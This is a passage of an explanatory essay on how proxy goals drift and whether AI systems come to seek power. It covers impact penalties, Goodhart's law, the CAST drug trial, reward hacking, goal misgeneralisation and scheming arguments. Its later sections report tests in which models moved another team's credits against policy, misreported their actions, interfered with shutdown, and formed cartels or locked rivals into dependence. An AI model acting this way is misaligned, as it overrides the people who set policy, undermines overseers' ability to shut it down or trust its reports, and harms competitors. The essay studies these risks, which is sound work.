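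Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one. For each auxiliary goal, the agent estimates how well it could do if it took a given action now and then pursued only that goal. It compares this with how well it could do if it took a baseline action, such as doing nothing, and pays a penalty for the difference. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets it out, the agent maximises roughly

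R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / scale(s)

R is the main reward, a₀ is the baseline action, and Qᵢ is the score the agent could attain on the i-th auxiliary goal. The designer chooses λ, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. The scale is often the total the agent could attain after the baseline action.

Suppose the treasurer could attain 10 points on each of two auxiliary goals if he did nothing, and 16 on one and 14 on the other if he seized a neighbour's land. The changes add up to 10 and the scale is 20, so the penalty is 0.5λ. If the seizure is worth 1.5 points to his main goal, he goes ahead when λ is 1 but not when λ is 4.

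In the experiments, which used simple environments, agents with this penalty behaved conservatively and still did their tasks effectively, even when the auxiliary goals were random and held no information about what the designers wanted. This fits the instrumental convergence argument, because if power helps with most goals, a random sample of goals should be enough to detect a large gain in power.

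Because the formula uses absolute changes, it also penalises losses of power. This is useful for the factory robot, which could otherwise break equipment without penalty. But if the treasurer built a firebreak that used up the fund and lowered both attainable scores from 10 to 5, the penalty would be 0.5λ, the same as for seizing the land. So AUP discourages grabbing resources without encouraging their use.

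Another difficulty with the scale is that an agent could gain a lot of power for a small penalty by gaining it gradually. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, and the treasurer receives 24 offers in a row, each of which would raise what he could attain by 10%. Accepting them all would multiply what he could attain by almost ten, and the penalty would be 0.1λ for each offer, or 2.4λ in total. The penalty for a single offer with the same total effect would be almost 9λ.

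The agent must also estimate what it could attain. A program in a small grid can learn this by trial and error, but the founder would need to know how well her successors could pursue many different goals over two centuries, which is harder than her original problem.

### Writing the treasurer's contract

Suppose the founder wants the treasurer to raise money without hoarding it. If she gives him a point each year for every million in the fund, he will never want to spend any. If she instead gives him a point for every million that comes in and subtracts nothing when money leaves, he can earn points each year by lending out the same million and collecting it again. She should also subtract a point for every million that leaves, so that lending and collecting earns him nothing.

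That is enough for a treasurer who sees the whole future and cares about the forest, because the theorem guarantees that the points won't change his best plan. But this treasurer can see only five years ahead. Over that period, ignoring discounting, his points add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. He sees no reward from the forest in that time, so he tries to finish with the highest potential, as Shannon's chess program chooses moves to reach the position with the highest score. If the potential counts only money, he will refuse to spend a fund of 10 million on a firebreak.

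Suppose instead that the potential also includes 20 points for the young trees, which will burn without the firebreak. He loses 10 points if he pays for it and 20 if he refuses, so he pays. The best potential would be the true value of each situation for the forest. The founder doesn't know that value, but foresters can help her estimate how much the trees are worth compared with the money.

His retirement raises a similar problem. If he leaves after ten years and keeps the points for whatever is in the fund, he has a reason to avoid spending in his last year. She could deduct the final potential when he leaves so that the bonuses cancel completely, but then his total would be the same whatever he had done, and he would have no reason to work well unless he cared about the forest. If he cares only about his points, she has to let him keep the final points and make sure that they reflect the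 state of the trees as well as the fund.

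## How else does a proxy drift away from its goal?

A proxy can also go wrong when everyone remembers what it is for. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen: people select for noise, push the measure to extremes, break the causal link between the measure and the goal, or give somebody else a reason to interfere.

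### Selecting for noise

Suppose the founder chooses her successor by how much money each candidate has raised in the past. A candidate's record, M, depends partly on G, how much the candidate would do for the forest, and partly on an error X, which covers things like a lucky year or a rich uncle:

M = G + X

Suppose also that G and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and the same variance. If a candidate scores 4, the founder should expect G to be 2, because G and X have the same distribution and so contribute equally on average. In general, the expected G is M multiplied by G's share of the total variance. If the error X had three times the variance of G, the expected G for a score of 4 would be 1.

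Manheim and Garrabrant point out that any inexact measure has this problem, but it is fairly mild. If G and X each have a variance of 1, the highest scorer among 100 candidates will have a score of about 3.5 and a G of about 1.8, on average. A founder who could see G directly would get 2.5. A founder who can see only the scores still does best by choosing the highest one, and she would gain by interviewing more people. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because the right discount for a score can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

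But much depends on the error being normally distributed. Suppose 99 records in 100 are exactly right, and the hundredth contains a typing mistake drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. The candidate with the best record out of ten then delivers about 1.5 on average. Among 1,000 candidates, about ten will have a mistake in their records, and one of those ten will almost certainly have the best record. That person is no better than average, so the founder does worse choosing from 1,000 candidates than from ten.

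El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The assumption that errors are independent of the goal is also convenient but may fail, since the best fundraisers may be people who spend little time in the woods. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the law without this assumption.

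### What happens at the extremes

Suppose the founder studies other forest trusts, all with funds of up to 5 million, and finds that the richer ones keep their forests more often. Unknown to her, a forest's chance of surviving, in percent, is

20 + 4x − 0.1x²

where x is the size of the fund in millions. In the range she can observe, the last term never takes away more than 2.5 points, so a straight line fits well. A line through the two ends of that range would lead her to expect a 90% chance with a fund of 20 million. The true figure is 60%, which is as high as it gets. With 40 million the chance is back to 20%, perhaps because trustees with that much money to manage stop visiting the hillside.

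Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this case, in which the founder's model was too simple, from a *change in regime*, in which a different relationship takes over beyond some point. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another way higher up, above the boundary layer. A law that let the state take over estates of more than 5,000 hectares would have a similar effect on the founder's plans, and no amount of data about smaller estates would reveal it. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure especially frightening because it can come with little or no warning.

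The idea that more power is always better has the same problem. Nearly everything people know about the usefulness of money and influence comes from ordinary amounts, so an agent that keeps accumulating them relies on a pattern nobody has checked beyond that range.

### Breaking the causal link

Forests whose wardens hold an advanced certificate might lose fewer trees. Perhaps the course teaches useful skills, or perhaps people who love woods are more likely both to take the course and to go out in a storm to prop up a young oak. If devotion is the explanation, the founder can still use certificates to choose among applicants, because certificate holders are more devoted. But if she pays her present wardens to take the course, they will gain certificates without becoming more devoted.

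*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because they are more informative. A program trained to score answers may then learn to reward length, and selecting answers by their scores produces longer ones that are no better.

Even someone who understands the causes perfectly can run into this difficulty. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who chooses a windy area for windmills. If the planner builds enough of them, the windmills change the wind.

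### The heart-drug trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors can count extra beats on a portable recorder, but finding out whether a drug prevents deaths takes many patients and many months. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) summarises a pilot study in which encainide, flecainide and moricizine reduced extra beats more than a placebo did. Extra beats also became less frequent in the placebo group during the first few weeks. If doctors had picked patients partly for their high counts, selection for noise would explain some of that drop.

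The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether suppressing extra beats would save lives. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. If they found one, the patient was randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo, and neither patient nor doctor knew which. So everyone in the comparison had already been treated successfully, as measured by the proxy.

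By the end of March 1989, according to *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial had recruited 2,309 patients, and 1,727 of them had reached the random assignment. The results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months were:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats, plus non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

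The drugs multiplied the death rate by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or roughly one extra death for every 22 patients. The editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* says the figures surprised the trial's safety board when it reviewed them on 11 April. The researchers stopped giving patients the two drugs. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs, compared with 26 among 743 on placebo.

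The researchers kept testing moricizine in patients at higher risk, but ended that trial early too, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

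Extra beats were a real warning sign, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats missed, which violates the surrogacy assumption. The trial's researchers discovered the harm only because they had counted deaths, and they could not establish how the drugs caused it.

The case has become a standard example in arguments for trusting trials over reasoning about how a drug works. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses a different reading by Holman, who blames the drug industry's financial interests and denies that the case settles which kind of evidence is better. Holman's account may help explain why doctors relied on the count for so long, but it doesn't make the count a better guide to survival.

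People can also generalize too far from the trial. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* objects that medical guidelines later warned against flecainide and similar drugs for patients with quite different heart conditions, without relevant data. Deaths among heart attack survivors are themselves only a proxy for what would happen to other patients.

### People who want something else

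The founder might choose trustees for their influence, measured by how many councillors they know. Suppose a developer who wants to build a golf course on the hillside learns this and spends a year introducing five of his friends to every councillor in the county. If the founder then appoints the five best-connected of her hundred candidates, all five could be his friends. If she chose five candidates at random, she would probably appoint at most one of them.

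Manheim and Garrabrant connect this kind of manipulation with *Campbell's law*, which says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it. The developer had his own goal from the start, but in other cases the person using the measure creates the problem by paying for results. According to a story that may not be true, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. If the founder paid her staff for each new ally, they would have a reason to sign up people who had never heard of the forest.

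Secrecy would help the founder a little, since the developer can't train his friends for a test he doesn't know about. Her other precautions might not help at all. Halving every score to allow for luck doesn't change who scores highest.

### Why more training can make things worse

The founder's proxies fail for reasons that depend on her circumstances. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation that applies to learning programs in general. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then along the face in whatever direction still increases the proxy reward.

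The founder's working week gives a version in two dimensions. She has up to ten hours to divide between fundraising and forestry. Each hour of fundraising truly benefits the forest by 1 point and each hour of forestry by 3, but her proxy gives 3 points for fundraising and 1 for forestry. Starting from nothing, she increases both in the proportion that raises her score fastest. When she runs out of hours, she can raise it further only by giving up forestry:

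| | Fundraising | Forestry | Proxy score | True benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Runs out of time | 7.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 25 | 15 |
| Highest score | 10 hours | 0 hours | 30 | 10 |

The angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 53° in this example. At any angle below 90°, improving the proxy also raises the true reward at first, because the policy can move freely. The risk begins when the policy reaches a boundary and has to change direction. Karwowski and colleagues show that each change of direction reduces the proxy reward the policy gains for the distance it moves, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as training goes on.

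Researchers made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one, then trained agents on them in small mazes, branching trees and randomly generated worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The fall was less severe for myopic agents, which care mostly about the near future. The rate could be quite different for real proxies, because people's mistakes in designing a reward are not random.

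Karwowski and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The designer has to know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most some θ. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the gain per unit of distance when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. For the founder, ‖R‖ is about 3.16 and sin θ is 0.8, so the threshold is about 2.5. Once she runs out of hours, she gains only 1.4 per unit, so she stops there and keeps her benefit of 15.

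The rule is cautious because it has to work for every true reward within the angle. Suppose the founder had a better proxy, with 3 points for fundraising and 4 for forestry. Once she ran out of hours, she would raise her score further by trading fundraising for forestry, ending with ten hours of forestry and a true benefit of 30. The rule would stop her at about 21. In the experiments, it prevented the fall every time but reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

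### Is any proxy safe to maximise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a higher proxy reward can never mean a lower true reward. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. It ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one.

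The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot can clean the kitchen for certain and the attic with a probability of 90%. The proxy gives this plan 0.9 points, less than the 1 point it gives for cleaning only the attic, even though the plan's true value is 1.9 and that of cleaning only the attic is 1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The result also holds when only policies that score near the maximum on the proxy are considered. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists.

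The paper that defines hackability acknowledges that its definition is very strict. A proxy that rewards washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes but solve climate change, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy. So a hackable proxy could mislead an agent but won't necessarily do so.

Later work has used a less strict definition of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Optimising the proxy counts as hacking only if it leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback rules out hacking in this sense. This result is more encouraging than the theorem of Skalse and colleagues,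 but doing no worse than the base policy is a modest aim, and the method depends on someone supplying feedback.

### When the metric replaces the value

The founder may once have wanted old oaks, nesting birds and a place where people could walk. In her annual report, she gives the number of hectares under trees because it is easy to count. After years of reporting this number, she may want hectares instead. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases where a simple metric replaces a person's richer values. The founder could then cover the hillside with fast-growing spruce and feel that she had succeeded.

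In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees with Nguyen that something is going wrong in such cases but finds it unclear what. All proxies leave something out, and people need them to make decisions when their real values are too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad results.

Neth's answer uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which improving any feature of the world uses up limited resources and the proxy covers only some of the features. An agent that maximises the proxy reduces every feature the proxy omits to its lowest possible level, because any resources it could still take from those features would raise the proxy further.

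Maximising an incomplete proxy can still improve on the starting point. In one of Neth's examples, the true value of a situation is happiness plus beauty, and the best available combination is about 3.3 of each. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4.

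Neth proves that maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start if the world meets a condition called *Actual Balance*. The condition requires that some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and that every possible situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. A fund that ignores trees meets the condition because the founder has some young oaks, and no amount of money would make up for felling them all to sell the timber.

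The theorem describes what eventually happens, but not how soon, so Neth accepts that a proxy may be fine for someone who doesn't optimize it too hard. Neth's most practical suggestion is to follow a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires less knowledge than Karwowski and colleagues' rule because it doesn't involve estimating an angle. It still depends on noticing that things are getting worse, and Neth points out that any decline may be delayed or have other causes.

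### When nobody sees the result

With a thousand forests and a thousand years, the founder could deal with most of these problems. She could compare candidates' records with what they later achieved and learn how much to discount the records. She would see what very large funds do to a forest. She could send a randomly chosen half of her wardens on the course to test its effect. She could also find out which of her trustees had been working for a developer.

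Even fairly quick feedback can be hard to interpret. Before the heart-drug trial, the records on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients and, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), gave no sign of the danger. One in 13 patients on these drugs died during the trial, but a doctor without a placebo group could easily have blamed the deaths on their damaged hearts. If the forest dies in a drought in its 150th year, the trustees will have no second forest to compare it with when judging whether better wardens would have saved it.

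A bad proxy also does more damage the longer it goes undetected. If each year of following one reduces the forest's chance of surviving by 1%, trustees who discover the mistake after five years have lost about 5% of that chance. After 60 years they have lost 45%. Meanwhile the fund keeps growing, which looks like a reason to trust the proxy more and pursue it harder. The developer finds out within months whether his methods work, so he can improve them many times before the trustees learn anything from the trees. And if the trustees have by then come to think of their goal as hectares instead of oaks, they may see nothing wrong with a hillside of spruce.

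## Do AI systems come to pursue resources and power?

An AI system could come to gather resources in two ways. It could work out that money or computing power would help with its task, or training could reward it so often for gathering them that they become a final goal. Similarly, a treasurer might guard a fund because he can see what it will pay for, or because years of bonuses for raising money have taught him to value it for its own sake.

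Once more computing power stops being useful, a system that values it for itself should keep gathering it, while a system that wants it only as a means should stop. In a simpler case, someone has asked for the resource. A program instructed to make money is only doing its job when it makes money, although it may also seek other kinds of power along the way that nobody asked for.

### How training could build in a proxy

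*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) explained how training could produce the wrong final goal before anyone had demonstrated it. Developers choose the score that training improves, but they don't directly choose the trained system's final goal, because training only favours behaviour that scores well. A system is *proxy-aligned* if it pursues a proxy for the intended goal and scores well because the two are correlated in training.

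One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well in training, but if it later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so to have more to sweep. Another robot's goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors while they are the easiest source of dust, then moves on to the soil in a potted plant. The paper calls the sweeping robot *side-effect aligned* because clean floors are a side effect of pursuing its goal. It calls the dust collector *instrumentally aligned* because cleaning floors is its means of getting dust.

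Training may favour proxies for the same reason that natural selection favoured a taste for food: they save the agent from working out how its actions affect a distant result. According to the paper, this advantage should matter most in complex environments, which also contain more proxies to learn. If so, training is most likely to instil a proxy in tasks whose results are hardest to track.

Watching the system during training may not reveal what it has learned. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system whose goal is light and one whose goal is pressing the button will behave identically until somebody unplugs the lamp.

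### Collecting too many keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports examples of *goal misgeneralisation* in simple video games, where an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations. The agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

In one game, an agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It needs a key to open a chest, each key works once, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys at the top of the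 screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game to explain why training might not correct this. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues both keys and chests behaves almost the same as one that pursues only chests. It may pick up keys a little too early, but it still opens chests with them. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that pursues both makes long detours for at least seven keys it can't use. Small detours also carry little penalty, because Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 100-step delay reduces the value of a later reward by only about 10%.

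The agent collected extra keys that nobody had asked for and that no longer helped with anything, which makes it the clearest example of a system that treats a means as an end. But it may be too much to say that the agent wanted keys. It had no memory and reacted only to the current screen, so it may have just learned to move towards anything that looked like a key.

Another of their experiments gives more reason for caution. An agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. One part of the program chose actions, and another, which estimated the value of each situation, scored positions beside the end wall highest. Yet when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. The two parts had learned different proxies, so it is hard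 to say what goal the agent as a whole was pursuing.

More varied training made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the tests, even when only 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a case that depends on how long training episodes last. An agent gathers apples in a world with monsters and can pick up shields for protection. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, the monster and the shield both disappear. In 200-step test games, an agent trained on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step games. Its training games had ended while there were still monsters to fear. An agent trained on 100-step games also saw the world after the monsters had gone, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games. The founder's trustees might likewise go on saving for emergencies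 if they had only ever known years of danger.

### Does training leave power-seeking likely?

The theorems about power compare goals without accounting for how an agent got them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals for which an agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. They call these goals the *training-compatible goal set*.

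Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation where it can either switch itself off or go somewhere else. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so the training rewards reveal nothing about how it values them. The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose the agent's goal makes switching off the best choice. The off state must then have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to, because the agent would collect the off state's reward only once.
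2. Swap the off state's reward with the reward of one of those other states. The new goal fits the training equally well, but now the agent does better by staying on.
3. If there are *n* states the agent could keep returning to, there are *n* such swaps, and each produces a different goal.

So for every goal that favours switching off, at least *n* favour staying on. If training picks at random from the goals consistent with it, the agent stays on with a probability of at least n/(n+1). With nine states to return to, that minimum is 90%.

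The proof assumes that the discount factor is high enough for repeated visits to count for more than a single one, and that no state has a negative reward. If every available state had a negative reward, an agent might do better by switching itself off.

The most doubtful assumption is that the agent's goal is chosen at random from those that fit its training. An agent that had learned to do what people ask would probably carry that goal into the new situation and switch off if somebody told it to, but the theorem gives this goal no more weight than any other that fits. The theorem also assumes that the new situation has nothing in common with the old ones, so training cannot help. Krakovna and Kramar present these assumptions as simplifications for later work to relax.

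In the video games, the agents learned to pursue keys, shields and the right-hand end of the level, all of which had gone with success in training. This suggests that the goals systems learn in training aren't random. It is some reason to expect systems to value resources if resources regularly helped them in training, and an equally good reason to expect them to value following instructions if that regularly helped them.

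### What would a more capable system learn to want?

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce goals that lead to power-seeking even if it never rewarded power directly. A system with far-reaching goals of its own would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high scores, which would reinforce the goals that motivated it.

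The argument assumes that the system's goals survive all this practice. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith doubts that they would survive unchanged. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. All the while, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good brick-stacking more likely. The altruist starts stacking bricks as a means to the money, but the machine strengthens whatever leads to stacking them well. Carlsmith thinks the altruist might come to love the finer points of stacking bricks and feel revulsion at a badly placed one.

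Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out a further problem. If a system whose final goal is paperclips and one whose final goal is staples would both behave perfectly in training, nothing in the training stops one goal from changing into the other. So the more widely instrumental convergence holds, the less we can infer about a system's final goal from its good behaviour in training.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) tries to assign probabilities to the goals that Agent-3 might end up with. Agent-3 is an imaginary system that can do a research engineer's work ten times faster and more cheaply. It might adopt the goals in its written specification, the goals its developers intended, a distorted version of either, or a desire for reward itself. It might also acquire proxies or convergent instrumental goals as final goals. For example, it might become curious because learning is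 often useful, or accumulate resources because they often help. If it had trained on thousands of computer games, it might like making scores go up, and a score counter on its screen could then distract it from its work.

Training might instil proxy goals because many different proxies would earn high reward. Kokotajlo also cites some evidence from experiments with AI and from people, who mostly care about things other than their own reinforcement. But the intended goals would earn high reward too, so training might instil those instead, and some proxies may be harder for neural networks to learn than the intended goals. A further objection to convergent goals in particular is that they make up only a small part of all the proxies a system could learn.

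Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that proxies or convergent goals will feature prominently in what drives Agent-3, and two fellow forecasters give 80% and 50%. In the same order, the three give 25%, 5% and 40% to the written specification, and 50%, 5% and 20% to reward. The figures can total more than 100% because several kinds of goal could matter at once. They also don't separate power from other proxies, so a forecaster could give 80% and still think Agent-3 was unlikely to value power for its own sake. Kokotajlo describes all three forecasters as extremely uncertain, and the spread from 5% to 50% for reward suggests that this uncertainty is warranted.

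### Taking credits from another team

Tests of language models can provide some evidence. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven kinds of office work in simulated computer systems. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the instructions didn't mention. In one, a team's cloud-computing budget is about to run out. The model can scale back services and ask for more money, or it can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the shortcut is to submit a job from an account that has more computing power than the model's own account.

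Each task came in eight versions, and each model did every version three times, which made 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Six of the eight versions show what made the difference:

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Policy forbids the shortcut | 4 |
| Policy forbids it, and success is critical | 4 |
| Policy is vague | 14 |
| Policy permits it | 17 |
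| Policy permits it, but it doesn't help with the task | 1 |
| Policy forbids it, and the official procedure is blocked | 37 |

If the models had valued credits or control for their own sake, we would expect them to take these when the policy allowed it, whether or not doing so helped with the task. They did so once in 210 runs. When the shortcut was useful, they took it 17 times, and when nothing else would work, they took it 37 times, even though the policy forbade it. So the models mostly sought credits and control as a means to complete an assigned task, though nobody had asked them to seek either.

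Individual runs fit this reading. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and found that in 83 of them the model used the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official procedure first. When GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short, it moved them from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

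Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none in 168 runs each, though their true rates could still be as high as about 2%. When the blocked version was repeated with the Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They did so in only 4 of 18 runs after a reminder of the policy, and in 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem.

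Earlier tests often looked at one kind of behaviour or put models under special pressure. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues count He and colleagues' InstrumentalEval (2025) among these tests. Their own tasks are more ordinary, but they are short and no real person stands to lose anything. Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The researchers found only 11 runs in which a model clearly voiced this suspicion, but they can't tell how often models had it without saying so. Some models gave misleading accounts of what they had done, though this doesn't prove they meant to deceive anyone.

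### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Other tests concern survival, the first item on Bostrom's list. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown so they could finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar test, mainly on the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model asks for maths problems one at a time and must submit all its answers at the end. When it receives the third problem, it learns that asking for the next one will shut down the machine. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times:

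| What the model learns | Immediate compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure overstates how badly the model behaved, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save its work or submit answers early.

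The last version shows most clearly why the model resisted. Once it had submitted its answers, staying on no longer helped with the task, and it stopped resisting. A model that valued survival for its own sake would still have had reason to resist. The researchers conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. The model was told to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, with no stated priority between them. It also often considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

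The clarified instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. In a small independent replication, BlueDot found that o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with the clearer ones. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Palisade's own clarifications reduced resistance without eliminating it, so the result depends a lot on the exact wording.

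A commenter on the Google DeepMind write-up objects that unclear instructions are not an alternative to instrumental convergence as an explanation. The commenter argues that the model inferred that staying on would help with its task, as the theory predicts, and that clear instructions merely outweighed that reason. Someone replying distinguishes a *narrow* form of convergence, where shutdown would interfere with the task at hand, from a *general* form, where training has made a model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. They accept that the test shows the narrow form but deny that it is evidence for the general one.

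Neither side claims that the models valued survival for its own sake, but they disagree about what to expect next. The commenter thinks that training on longer tasks will strengthen this kind of reasoning, and that developers can't write instructions against every harmful method a model might discover. Models may also resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to any task. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the University of California think that models which acted to preserve other models may have learned this behavior from human data.

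### Running a vending machine for a year

Office tasks and maths problems end quickly. The company Andon Labs tests models on a longer job, running a simulated vending machine business. Early models sometimes lost track of what was happening. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run of about 18 simulated days in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It couldn't stock the machine, announced that the business was closed, and then complained about being charged fees.

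Later models do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which a model runs the business for a simulated year and its score is the average of five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism.

The instructions ask the models to make money, so their pursuit of it is not evidence of a convergent goal, but their methods are more informative. In a version where several models compete, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", with the aim of dictating his prices. Nobody had asked the model to gain power over its rivals, but such power is useful for almost any business goal.

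In another test in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechFeed reports 11 broken agreements for Opus 5, 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered its rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices.

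Better models do not inevitably use these tactics. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using them, although it still formed some cartels, and that it earned less than its predecessors. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

In all these cases the models sought control as a means to profit. The simulations don't show whether any model would keep a rival dependent after doing so stopped being profitable. A simpler explanation is that the models were playing a business game to win, as people do when they bankrupt their friends at Monopoly. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models can tell a simulation from the real world as reliably as people can.

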